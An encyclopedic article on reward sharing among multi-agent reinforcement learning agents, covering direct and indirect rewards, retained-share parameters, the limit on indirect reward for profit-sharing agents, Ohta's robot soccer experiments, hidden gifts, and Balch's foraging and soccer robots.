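# Reward sharing between learning agents: direct and indirect rewards, cooperation and competition

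## What it means for learning agents to share rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes, to collect more reward in the long run. It learns from the reward alone, without being told which action was right.

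Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several learning agents in one environment, where each agent's actions can affect the others' rewards. Under reward sharing, an agent learns from the rewards the environment gives other agents as well as its own. The system's designer can impose such a scheme, or the agents can arrive at one themselves. The usual aim is to give each agent a reason to stop harming the others, and perhaps to begin helping them, because it benefits when they succeed. However, sharing usually makes it harder for an agent to tell which rewards its own actions caused.

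### Several learners in one environment

The standard model is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as having a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and everyone's actions. Each agent has its own reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and actions.

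A fairly simple example is Commons Harvest, an environment in which Willis, Du and colleagues trained agents for *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). Seven agents move around a map picking apples, and each agent receives a reward of 1 for every apple it picks. Apples grow back with a probability proportional to the number left in the patch, so a patch stripped bare never recovers.

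An agent's own reward is the reward the environment gives it before any sharing. The collective return is the sum of all agents' own rewards over an episode (one complete run of the game), and it is used to judge whether sharing helped. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) uses the same undiscounted sum and calls it social welfare. The sum does not depend on how rewards are distributed among agents, so rewards of 10 and 2 give the same collective return as 6 and 6.

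The simplest way to train the agents is to make each one an independent learner, which learns from its own signal and treats the others as part of the environment. This is convenient but not quite accurate, because the others are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. This problem is called non-stationarity. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if the agents settle on fixed, non-random policies, they have reached an equilibrium, which is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

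An equilibrium can be bad for every agent in it. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues began with one agent and added more. With two to four agents, the orchard survived in all five training runs. With five to seven, the harvest collapsed because the agents stripped the patches and nothing grew back, which left all of them worse off. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole apple, but the loss from slower regrowth is spread across the group, so the picker bears less of it as the group grows.

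### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest game with the orchard's problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose once between cooperating and defecting. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds the game's payoffs from two rules. An agent gains 1 if it defects and gives the other agent 3 if it cooperates. The table lists the row agent's reward first.

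| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1 whatever the other does, from 3 to 4 if the other cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects. It also lowers the other agent's reward by 3. Both agents therefore defect, which is the only equilibrium, and their collective return is 2 instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated. A game like this, in which each agent can gain by defecting although all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma.

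Now let each agent learn from the average of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation still yields 3 and mutual defection 1, but the mixed outcomes yield 2 to both. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting; against a defector, it gets 2 and 1. Cooperating is now better in both cases, although the environment pays exactly what it paid before. (Averaging is more than this game needs; a smaller amount of sharing would also end the dilemma.)

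### The general rule

Averaging is one case of a wider rule, in which agent *i* learns from a weighted sum of everybody's own rewards:

signal of agent i = w₁ᵢ r₁ + w₂ᵢ r₂ + … + wₙᵢ rₙ

Here *n* is the number of agents, r₁ is the own reward of agent 1, and w₁ᵢ is the weight with which that reward enters agent *i*'s signal. One term of the sum is what remains of the agent's own reward. The other terms together are its received reward. (Received reward is not quite the "indirect reward" of the older literature, a term that two papers define in different ways.)

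A selfish agent puts a weight of 1 on its own reward and 0 on everyone else's. If every weight is 1/*n*, all agents get the same signal, the mean of all own rewards, and this is a team reward. Between the two lies partial sharing, for which Willis and colleagues use a single number, the retained share *s*. Each agent keeps the fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

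signal of agent i = s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' own rewards)

Suppose two agents earn rewards of 10 and 2, and each keeps three quarters of its reward and gives the rest to the other. The first keeps 7.5 and receives 0.5, so it learns from a reward of 8. The second keeps 1.5 and receives 2.5, so it learns from a reward of 4. If each kept half instead, both would learn from a reward of 6.

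Weights can also be negative, so that an agent gains when another loses. OpenAI used negative weights to train OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. The training procedure subtracted the enemies' average reward from each agent's reward (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). If two opponents earn 10 and 2, the same subtraction changes their rewards to 8 and −8.

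### One quantity under three names

Papers on the subject express the degree of sharing in different parameters, and a reader who compares the numbers directly will go wrong.

Peysakhovich and Lerer work mostly with two agents and a "prosociality" α. The agent's signal is (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, so for two agents α is simply 1 − *s*. OpenAI's parameter is "team spirit", τ. There the signal is (1 − τ) times the agent's own reward plus τ times the team's mean. The mean already contains the agent's own reward, so a little of what the agent gives up comes straight back to it:

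s = 1 − τ + τ/n, or the other way round, τ = n(1 − s)/(n − 1)

| Retained share s | α, two agents | τ, two agents | τ, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (selfish) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 (team reward for two) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 (team reward for five) | 0.8 | none | 1 |

How heavily an agent weighs its own reward against another agent's depends on the size of the group as well as the share it retains, so a retained share is hard to interpret without the number of agents. In a pair, an agent that retains 0.75 of its reward weighs its own reward three times as heavily as its partner's. In a group of seven with the same retained share, each of the other six gets only about 0.04 of the agent's reward, and the agent weighs its own reward 18 times as heavily as any one of theirs.

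When an agent's weight on its own reward is below 1/*n*, it values another's reward more than its own, which no team spirit between 0 and 1 can express. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against such weights. An agent that puts a weight α near 1 on its partner's reward may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair, whereas with α of at most 0.5 it gives up reward only when its partner gains more than it loses. To extend α to larger groups, they mention mixing the agent's own reward with either the average or the sum of everyone's rewards. With the sum, the agent's own reward counts for less and less as the group grows.

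### Dividing a fixed total, or adding to it

In the example of 10 and 2, the rewards from the environment add up to 12, and so do the two signals, 8 and 4. Sharing redistributes the total without changing it whenever each agent splits its own reward into fractions that add up to one. Willis and colleagues impose this condition, as do Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*.

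Other schemes raise or lower the total reward. If both agents learn from the sum instead of the mean, each gets 12, for a total of 24. A prosocial agent in the sense of Peysakhovich and Lerer changes only its own signal. If only the agent that earned 2 is prosocial, with α at 0.25, its signal rises to 4 while its partner still learns from 10, for a total of 14. If only the agent that earned 10 is prosocial, the signals are 8 and 2, for a total of 10.

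The distinction sometimes makes no difference to the learning algorithm. When both agents are prosocial to the same degree, their signals are 8 and 4, just as under redistribution, and an agent that learns from the sum ranks outcomes exactly as one that learns from the mean. The distinction matters when the rewards stand for something real. A designer who controls every agent can write any number into the training signal, but when agents have separate owners and trade money or timber, any extra has to come from somewhere. Willis and colleagues raise this objection to added rewards, though their own scheme requires binding agreements and a currency that all the agents value equally. Yi and colleagues object instead that gifts and incentive payments alter the objective the agents were supposed to optimise.

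Added reward is also why the collective return should be measured before sharing. If two agents each receive the sum of both their rewards, their combined reward doubles even though no more apples have grown.

### When one agent's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents' own rewards always cancel. If one agent earns 1, the other earns −1, so their average reward is 0 after every move, whoever wins. Two agents that receive this average as their reward therefore have nothing to learn from.

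As agents in a two-player zero-sum game share more of their rewards, their incentive to win gradually shrinks and then reverses. An agent that earns reward *r* and keeps a share *s* gets *s* × *r* from itself and (1 − *s*) × (−*r*) from its opponent, for a total of (2*s* − 1) × *r*. When *s* is 0.75, this total is half the original reward, and each agent still tries to win. At 0.5 it is always zero. Below 0.5 its sign flips, and each agent does best by losing. Sharing cannot raise the collective return, which is zero however they play. It can help only where the agents' behaviour can change the collective return, as it can among teammates.

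### Two effects of sharing

Sharing rewards changes which policy would earn a learning agent the most reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging the players' rewards turned cooperation from the worse choice into the better one. Sharing also changes how well the agent can learn which policy earns the most.

The second effect comes from credit assignment, the task of working out which agent, and which of its actions, brought about a reward. As Du and colleagues describe, when one agent does something useful while a teammate does something unhelpful, they cannot tell from a single shared reward which of them earned it. Suppose that a better action raises an agent's own reward by 1, and that every agent's own reward also fluctuates randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent learns from its own reward, the effect of the better action is as large as the noise. If it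 learns from the mean reward of 100 agents, the effect shrinks to 0.01, while the noise shrinks only to 0.1. The effect is then a tenth of the noise, so the agent needs about a hundred times as many trials to detect it equally well.

Sharing rewards can produce a lazy agent, which learns to do little because it receives the team reward whether or not it acts. Lazy agents can be hard to recognise. In Clean Up, another of the games in which Willis and colleagues trained agents, apples grow only while an agent keeps a river clean, and cleaning earns no direct reward. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full time and picked no apples. All of its reward came from the other agents, as a lazy agent's would, but the harvest depended on its cleaning.

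Researchers have long known of the tension between the two effects. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) called an agent's reward "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever that reward rises, and used "learnability" to mean how well a learning algorithm can be expected to optimise it. A team reward is factored by construction. But Tumer and Wolpert observed in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003) that it gives each agent a very poor signal-to-noise ratio, which gets worse as the group grows. In their experience, keeping agents from working at cross-purposes typically conflicts with giving each one a tractable learning problem.

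Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, ran one algorithm on two scenarios of a foraging game, with a summed reward and with separate ones. The summed reward led to cooperation in both scenarios. Separate rewards can speed up learning, especially with many agents, but they can also leave the agents stuck with poorly coordinated policies. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that drone networks had a higher success rate with individual rewards than with a shared one at all five task densities compared. It attributes the advantage in larger groups to credit assignment.

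Switching from selfish to shared rewards changes both what each agent aims for and how noisy its learning is, so a difference in collective return does not by itself show which change caused it. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) separates the two effects. It studies systems in which several language models each propose an answer, a router picks one, and only the chosen answer earns a reward. Suppose that two agents both have the right answer and the router picks the first with probability 0.8. If only the chosen agent receives the reward, the first receives 0.8 on average, even though the second agent's answer would have been just as good. The first agent therefore learns to get chosen, which is the wrong aim. Giving the reward to every agent corrects the aim, but chance in what the other agents do then adds noise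 to each agent's learning.

One way to reduce the noise in a shared reward is to subtract an estimate that does not depend on the agent's own answer. This leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, so any benefit has to come from lower noise. Nine agents learned faster with such a signal than with the plain shared reward. With three agents it made no detectable difference, which is roughly what one would expect if the noise grows with the number of agents sharing the reward.

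## Direct and indirect reward: two definitions and their first tests

When one agent in a group completes a task, the others may have helped it, hindered it or done nothing relevant. If only the agent that finishes gets a reward, the reward doesn't reinforce its helpers' actions. If every agent gets one, an idle agent may learn to repeat whatever it was doing. Around 2000, researchers in Japan began to study the choice of which agents to reward in terms of "direct" and "indirect" reward, though they disagreed about what the terms meant.

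In *Rationality of Reward Sharing in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Miyazaki and Kobayashi (1999) asked how large an indirect reward can safely be. In their scheme, an agent that completes the task gets a direct reward R, and each other agent gets an indirect reward of μ times R, where μ is zero or more. They proved an upper limit on μ for agents that learn with the profit sharing algorithm, and published a journal version in 2001.

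### How profit sharing learns

Despite its name, profit sharing does not divide reward among agents. An agent uses it to divide a single reward among the steps that led up to it. In *Experience-based Reinforcement Learning to Acquire Effective Behavior in a Multi-agent Domain*, Arai, Sycara and Payne describe a typical version. The agent keeps a table of rules, each of which pairs an observation with an action ("at this junction, go left") and has a weight. It chooses among the available actions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and remembers every rule it uses. The weights stay the same until a reward arrives. The agent then adds credit to every rule it used in the episode, which here runs from the starting point to the reward, and gives less credit to earlier steps:

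credit = γ^k × reward, for a rule used k steps before the last one

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5 and the reward is 100, the last rule gets 100, the one before it 50 and the one before that 25. The first move of a short route therefore gets more credit than the first move of a long one.

Q-learning, a better-known algorithm, updates a rule after every step, using an estimate of the next state's value. Arai and colleagues give an example in which this fails. An agent with limited sight cannot distinguish two places, one two steps from a reward and the other eight steps away. It treats both as one place five steps away. The false estimate also affects its choices in neighbouring states, and the agent shuttles between two states without reaching the goal. Profit sharing does not use estimates of the next state, so it tolerates ambiguous observations better. This helps in a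 group, where an agent often sees only part of the environment.

But an agent that credits every step of an episode also credits the useless ones. Suppose an agent is at a junction. It can reach the goal in three steps by going right, but going left leads to a dead end, and it has to come back. In one episode it twice goes left and comes back, then goes right, reaches the goal and gets a reward of 100. The table shows the credit that each action at the junction receives from this episode.

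| Discount γ | Credit for going right | Credit for going left (twice) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.9 |

With a discount of 1 or 0.8, the useless action receives more reinforcement because the agent used it more often, so the agent is more likely to go left the next time it reaches the junction.

"Rationality", in the title of Miyazaki and Kobayashi's paper, means that an agent avoids this trap. According to a 1994 project summary in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, a rational agent should not reinforce rules that are useless for getting a reward, and it should keep getting some reward. In a later chapter, *Exploitation-Oriented Learning XoL*, Miyazaki defines a rational policy as one whose expected reward per action is above zero, so a rational agent keeps reaching the goal, but not necessarily by a good route. Miyazaki acknowledges that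 the approach may not suit a search for the best policy.

Miyazaki and colleagues had worked out in 1994 when a single agent meets that standard. As Matsui and Ohwada explain in *Rationality of Profit Sharing Based on Expected Value* (2008), the credit for each step must be more than L times the total credit for all the steps before it, where L is the largest number of useful actions available in any one state. In the hardest case, each useful action leads straight to the goal and a single useless action leaves the agent where it is. If the agent tries each useful action in a different episode but repeats the useless one in all of them, the useless action gets credit from L episodes and each useful action gets credit from only one.

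If γ is the same at every step, the condition holds for episodes of any length as long as γ is at most 1/(L + 1). When only one action is useful, γ can be at most 0.5, which rules out the 0.8 in the table. (Matsui and Ohwada give the limit as 1/L, but with one useful action that would allow a discount of 1, which puts the useless action ahead.)

### The limit on indirect reward

Indirect reward makes the problem worse. Suppose one agent is going round in circles when another reaches the goal. The first agent gets μR, and profit sharing credits every step of its episode, although none contributed. In the junction example, the episode included a useful action that also got some credit, but here it may include none, so the discount does not prevent the problem.

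If such credit builds up faster than the credit from the agent's own successes, the agent learns to go round in circles and becomes a lazy agent. If every agent learns this, nobody completes the task and there is no reward left to share. Miyazaki and Kobayashi derived their condition by ruling out this outcome, in which the expected reward per action is zero:

μ < (M − 1) / (M^W × (1 − (1/M)^W₀) × (n − 1) × L)

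The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the largest number of rules that compete under the same observation, or roughly the number of actions an agent can choose from.
- L is the largest number of those rules that are rational, meaning useful for getting a reward.
- W is the length in steps of the longest episode of an agent that gets the direct reward.
- W₀ is the length of the longest episode of an agent that gets an indirect reward.
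- n is the number of agents.

Miyazaki and Kobayashi call the condition necessary and sufficient. Useless behaviour cannot win if μ is below the limit, but it can win in at least one possible situation if μ is at or above the limit.

For example, suppose three agents each choose among four actions, only one of which is useful, and episodes last at most three steps, so that M = 4, L = 1, n = 3 and W = W₀ = 3. Suppose also that R is 100 and that credit shrinks by a factor of four with each step back.

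An agent that reaches the goal in three steps credits its last action with 100, its second with 25 and its first with 6.25. A useless action can most easily get more credit than a useful one at the first step, where the useful action gets only 6.25. An agent that repeats one useless action three times and then gets an indirect reward credits that action with μ × (100 + 25 + 6.25), or 131.25μ. Either of the two other agents can bring it such a reward, so the useless action can get twice as much credit, 262.5μ. The useful action has more credit only if 262.5μ is less than 6.25, so μ must be below about 0.024. Miyazaki and Kobayashi's formula gives the same limit, 3/126, and can be derived by making the same comparison with letters in place of numbers.

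So when one agent earns 100, each of the others can get at most about 2.4. If a successful episode can take five steps instead of three, its first action earns only 0.39, and the limit drops to about 0.0015. In the next table, one quantity changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Limit on μ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.024 |
| Successful episodes of up to 5 steps (W = 5) | 0.0015 |
| Successful episodes of up to 10 steps (W = 10) | 0.0000015 |
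| Unsuccessful episodes of up to 10 steps (W₀ = 10) | 0.023 |
| 11 agents (n = 11) | 0.0048 |
| Two useful actions (L = 2) | 0.012 |
| Eight actions to choose from (M = 8) | 0.0068 |

The length of a successful episode affects the limit most, since each extra step divides it by M. How long the other agents have been wandering has little effect, because their early steps get almost no credit.

A team reward, which gives every agent the same reward (μ = 1), never satisfies the condition, so the guarantee never covers it. μ must be below the limit, and even if every episode lasts a single step, that limit is 1/((n − 1)L), which is at most 1.

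The scheme adds reward instead of dividing a fixed total, but μ can be converted into a retained share by comparing the weights. An agent puts a weight of 1 on its own reward and μ on each other agent's. With three agents, a μ of 0.024 corresponds to a retained share of about 0.95, and a μ of 0.0015 to a share above 0.99. Two players who shared this little in the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma would still defect.

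### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Researchers have mostly discussed whether this limit is too strict for the single-agent condition, and several found that it is. Matsui and Ohwada call the condition impractical. They argue that the worst case is very rare, and that an agent with many actions has to make its credit so small that it learns slowly. When they analysed the average case, they found that any discount from 0 to 1 leaves some useful action at least as likely, on average, as every other action. *A Rationally Oriented Forgettable Profit Sharing* (Koujaku, Watanabe and Igarashi, 2012) also reports that profit sharing is often slow in long tasks, because a suitable discount that satisfies the theorem is hard to find.

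In a ten-step episode with a reward of 100, the first action gets about 13 if the discount is 0.8, but only 0.002 if it is 0.3. Arai and colleagues used 0.3 in their experiments when they relied on the theorem to suppress loops. When they instead deleted loops from the agent's memory before assigning credit, they could use 0.8. In *Reinforcement Learning with Internal Reward for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Uwano, Tatebe and colleagues also deleted loops this way.

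However, deleting loops does not fully solve the problem of indirect reward. An agent can wander in the wrong direction without visiting the same place twice, and it will still credit every step when another agent succeeds.

The limit on μ is also a worst-case result, so exceeding it removes the guarantee but does not necessarily make the agents fail. Miyazaki and Kobayashi report that numerical examples confirmed their theorem's effectiveness. Miyazaki (2024) used the theorem again in *Enhanced Naive Agent in Angry Birds AI Competition via Exploitation-Oriented Learning*, with several agents that learned to select levels in the video game Angry Birds, and again found it useful.

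A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't measure how much the other agents helped. It gives the same limit on indirect reward whether the successful agent could have managed alone or depended on all the others. A designer can use it to work out how much indirect reward is safe, but not how much is worth giving.

### Two meanings of "direct"

Ohta's *Direct Reward and Indirect Reward in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003), written for the 2002 RoboCup robot soccer event, defines a reward as direct for an agent if it would not have come had that agent acted differently while all other agents acted the same. If the reward would still have come, it is indirect for that agent.

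As Ohta describes it, Miyazaki and Kobayashi's definition of direct reward depends on which agent acted last. Ohta's example is the pursuit game, in which several hunters on a grid try to catch a prey by surrounding it. Under their definition, the hunter that makes the final move gets the direct reward, and the others get indirect rewards. Ohta counts the reward as direct for the surrounding hunters too, because the prey would have escaped if any one of them had moved away.

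The definitions also differ on a pass that leads to a goal. If only the last action counts, the scorer gets a direct reward and the passer an indirect one. Under Ohta's definition, both players get a direct reward, because there would have been no shot without the pass.

| | Direct reward by last action (Miyazaki and Kobayashi) | Direct reward by counterfactual (Ohta) | Own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
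| **Hunters surround a prey** | The hunter that moves last | Every hunter needed for the capture | Any hunter the environment pays |
| **A pass leads to a goal** | The scorer | The scorer and the passer | Any player the environment pays |

Own and received rewards differ only in where they come from. Suppose the environment rewards the scorer, who gives some of that reward to the passer. The passer's reward is a received reward, but it is also direct by Ohta's definition, because the goal depended on the pass. If the environment instead rewards every player on the team, the goalkeeper's reward is an own reward, but it is indirect by Ohta's definition if the goalkeeper made no difference to the goal.

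Ohta's definition is closer to what a designer cares about, which is whether an agent's action mattered. But it is harder to apply because it requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the answer may depend on which alternative is considered. For example, if a player had passed to a different teammate, that pass might still have set up a goal.

The definition also classes rewards as indirect when agents back each other up. Suppose two defenders block an opponent and either one would have been enough. If only one of them had acted differently, nothing would have changed, so the reward is indirect for both, even though the team needed at least one of them. Ohta's own examples of indirect reward are rewards for teammates who guard opponents or defend their goal, but these fit his definition only if the play would have gone the same way without that player.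 If a defender stopped an attack and this made it possible for the team to score, the defender's reward is direct.

### Ohta's soccer experiment

Ohta saw the choice between the two rewards as a dilemma. If only direct contributors get a reward, each agent tries to reach the goal by itself and the agents compete. If all agents get a reward, some will reinforce bad policies, as can happen when an agent was merely exploring while a teammate succeeded. To see how each kind of reward affects learning, he trained one team with each in SoccerServer, a robot soccer simulator.

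The agents learned only where to stand, and Ohta programmed the rest of their behaviour by hand. A player that had lost sight of the ball looked for it, a player close enough to kick the ball shot, passed or cleared it, and the player nearest the ball chased it. All the others returned to their base positions and kept watching the ball. The opposing team followed the same program but had fixed base positions, so any difference in ability came from positioning.

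Each learning agent had its own neural network to rate the cells of a grid laid over the field. The network took in a cell's two coordinates and its distances from the closest teammate and the closest opponent, and predicted how much reward the agent would get if it made that cell its base position. The agent usually moved its base to the best-rated cell nearby, but one time in ten it picked a cell at random to explore.

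To train the networks, Ohta used a Monte Carlo method, which learns from the rewards that actually follow a choice. After choosing a position, the agent added up its rewards over a fixed number of later steps, with a discount of 0.9 per step. It then adjusted the network to move its prediction halfway towards this total. Like profit sharing, the method does not rely on an estimate of the next state's value. Ohta chose it because it is robust when the present observation omits information that matters for the future.

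The two experiments differed only in the reward rule:

- Under the direct rule, an agent got a reward when it kicked the ball itself.
- Under the indirect rule, an agent got a reward only when it saw a teammate kick the ball.

The second rule is more extreme than a team reward. If a kick counts as an agent's own reward, these agents had a retained share of zero and learned only from the rewards of others.

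Ohta measured success by the learning team's goals per minute, in runs of about 1,000 simulated minutes. The team improved quickly with direct reward and much more slowly with indirect reward, but in the end it scored at almost the same rate with both.

The agents with direct reward spread out across the field, though Ohta had expected them to crowd together where they could kick the ball often. He explains that only one agent can kick the ball at a time, so the agents learned to take different positions. The agents with indirect reward moved around the field as a group. This also surprised him, since agents rewarded for a teammate's kick should learn that one player is enough to chase the ball.

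He attributes the crowding to the simulator's vision. Players in SoccerServer cannot tell who is a teammate from far away, so an agent had to stay close to the others to see a teammate kick. The crowding therefore probably came from how this experiment delivered the reward, and there is little reason to expect it from indirect reward in general. For the same reason, the indirect rule does not quite match Ohta's own definition. An agent got no reward for a teammate's kick if it stood too far away to recognise the teammate, so the reward depended partly on where the agent chose to stand, which makes it partly direct.

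The similar final scores suggest that agents can learn to play well without any reward for their own kicks. But Ohta tested only one task, with much of the play programmed by hand, and shows a single learning curve for each rule. He also rewarded kicks but measured goals. A team can kick the ball often without scoring, so the result does not show how well either rule maximised the rewards the agents were learning from. He proposed starting with mostly direct reward and reducing it over time, but did not test a mixture of the two rules.

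### When the helper is invisible

Both definitions assume an observer who can see the whole game. A learning agent usually cannot, and may not know that another agent helped it. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a task around this problem. They use the term "hidden gift" for a helpful act that the beneficiary does not see, such as when a neighbour leaves a parking space free and the driver who takes it never finds out.

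The Manitokan task is named after a practice of Indigenous nations on the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use. Two agents move around a grid, and each has a locked door. An agent gets a small individual reward as soon as it opens its door. If both doors are open, each agent also gets a larger collective reward, equal to the sum of the individual rewards. There is only one key, so both doors can open only if the first agent to use the key then drops it for the other to find. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that picks up the key cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it.

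Under Ohta's definition, the collective reward is direct for both agents, because they would not have received it if the first had kept the key. If only the last action counts, the reward is direct for the agent that opens the second door and indirect for the one that gave up the key. Either way, the agents have no conflict of interest, since the first agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, and doing so can only help.

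Malenfant and Richards nevertheless found that none of the nine algorithms they tried learned to do it reliably. They trained each one ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task. By the end of training, every algorithm opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Random agents sometimes drop the key, but most of the trained agents learned to drop it less often or not at all.

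Several of these algorithms were supposed to be good at credit assignment. COMA, for example, compares the action an agent took with the other actions it could have taken while holding the other agents' actions fixed, which is close to the test in Ohta's definition. But COMA did especially badly, as did VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which combine the agents' individual value estimates into one for the whole team. Agents trained with these four methods almost stopped opening even their own doors. Malenfant and Richards suspect that, because the agents learned from shared value estimates, noise from the agents that had earned nothing drowned out the reward signal.

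To get agents to learn to give up the key, Malenfant and Richards first told each agent whether it was holding the key and whether its door was open, but this did not help. They then told each agent what its last action had been. Because the agents had a form of memory, they could now connect a collective reward with having dropped the key earlier. With this addition, agents that used a fairly simple policy gradient method, which directly makes rewarded actions more likely, opened both doors much more often than random agents. The more specialised algorithms still failed. Success fell when Malenfant and Richards removed either the individual or the collective reward, so the agents needed both in this task.

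Part of the difficulty is that the collective reward arrives only after the other agent has found the key and carried it to its door. Suppose this takes 20 steps. If the first agent used profit sharing with a discount of 0.5, the highest the single-agent theorem allows when one action is useful, it would credit the drop with about a millionth of the reward and give more credit to whatever it did while it waited. A discount steep enough to keep the agent from preferring useless loops can therefore also leave almost no credit for a useful act whose reward comes late.

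The other difficulty is non-stationarity. Early in training, the other agent may not know how to use the key, so dropping it brings no reward, though the same act may bring a large one later. Even the successful policy gradient agents had success rates that varied widely during training.

To make the agents' learning more stable, Malenfant and Richards split an agent's expected reward into an individual part and a collective part. They then added a correction to the learning rule to account for how the collective part changes with the other agent's policy. In a simpler version, called self-correction, each agent uses its own policy in place of the other's, on the grounds that the best policy is the same for both. In longer training runs, agents reached fairly high success rates with or without a correction, but results varied least with self-correction.

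They also compared self-correction with LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent takes account of how the other agent learns. Two versions of LOLA ended training with a similar median success rate but were less stable during it. Unlike LOLA, self-correction does not need access to the other agent's policy, but it requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is individual and which is collective, so it would not work for an agent that sees only the total.

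Malenfant and Richards ran these experiments with two agents in a small grid world. They point out that richer observations or a longer memory could make hidden gifts easier to learn. Agents that can talk to each other might agree beforehand to leave the key.

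## Individual or common reward: foraging robots and large groups

A designer who trains a team of robots to gather objects can reward each robot for the objects it delivers, or reward all of them whenever any robot delivers one. In the late 1990s, the roboticist Tucker Balch compared these rules in several tasks and found that individual reward worked better for gathering objects, while common reward worked better for robot soccer. Later research partly explains this difference, and why a common reward gets harder to learn from as the group grows.

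### Balch's foraging robots

Balch (1999), in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, trained teams of one to eight simulated robots to find red and blue objects on a field with obstacles and carry each object to the bin of its colour. Each robot had six ready-made skills, such as wandering, approaching the nearest red object and carrying an object to the blue bin. Every skill included avoiding obstacles and other robots. Each robot learned only which skill to use in which situation, based on nine yes-or-no features, such as whether it could see a blue object or was holding one. All the robots used Q-learning and began with random policies.

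Balch compared three reward rules:

- Local reward went only to the robot that delivered an object.
- Global reward went to every robot whenever any robot delivered an object.
- Shaped reward also went to individual robots, but it included rewards for steps along the way, such as picking up an object and moving towards the bin with it. The roboticist Maja Matarić had proposed this rule to speed up learning.

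Local reward is an agent's own reward, and global reward is close to a team reward. The two rewards are identical for a single robot, so any difference between them in larger teams comes from the other robots.

Teams with local reward and teams with shaped reward delivered almost the same number of objects in the time allowed, and both did as well as Balch's best hand-written strategy. Teams with global reward delivered fewer. To measure how quickly the robots settled on a policy, Balch counted how often a robot changed its preferred skill for a given situation. Teams of eight settled under all three rewards, and soonest with shaped reward. He still preferred the plain delivery reward unless learning had to be quick, because a shaped reward builds in more of the designer's ideas about how to do the task.

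Balch also wanted to know whether the robots would all learn the same policy or divide the work. He sorted each team into groups with similar policies and calculated its social entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_M log₂ p_M)

Here M is the number of groups and p₁ is the proportion of the team's robots in group 1. The formula is Claude Shannon's measure of information, applied to a team. It gives these values for a team of four:

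| Groups in a team of four | Social entropy |
|---|---|
| All four alike | 0 |
| Three alike, one different | 0.81 |
| Two pairs | 1 |
| One pair, two others | 1.5 |
| All four different | 2 |

The measure depends only on the number and sizes of the groups. As Balch (2000) points out in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, it does not depend on how much the groups differ, so a robot that narrowly misses being in a group counts the same as one that behaves completely differently.

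In every team of two or more foraging robots, global reward produced the most diversity, while shaped reward produced the least at all team sizes but one. More diverse teams tended to deliver fewer objects, and the correlation was strong.

Global reward could have caused both the diversity and the worse performance, so this result does not show that diversity made the teams worse. With local reward, the same action in the same situation earns every robot the same reward, so the robots tend to learn the same policy. But one robot's delivery under global reward can reinforce a different action in each of its teammates. The robots also started with different random policies, so each team was most diverse before it learned anything. Some of the diversity in the globally rewarded teams may have been left over from the start.

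### Robot soccer and pulling sticks

Two years earlier, in *Learning Roles* (1997), Balch had reported the opposite for a simulated soccer game. Teams of four learning robots played against a fixed team of three forwards and a goalie, which he had programmed by hand. A learning robot could tell only whether it was behind the ball. In each case it chose one of three skills: move to the ball, get behind the ball, or move to the back of the field. This allows nine policies per robot and 6,561 combinations for a team.

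With global reward, every robot got 1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponents scored. With local reward, only the robot nearest the ball got the 1 or −1. The global reward was therefore the sum of the local rewards, which makes it a team reward in the strict sense. The collective return was the difference in goals.

| | Local reward | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score in a ten-point game** | Lost 4–6 | Won 6–4 |
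| **Policy changes per game after 100 games** | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Social entropy** | 0 | 1.5 |
| **What the robots became** | Four forwards | One forward, with at least one goalie and one midfielder |

Balch trained ten teams with each rule, and every team followed the pattern in the last row. These robots had all started with the same blank policy, so their diversity came from learning to divide the work, whereas the diversity in the foraging teams could have been left over from the start.

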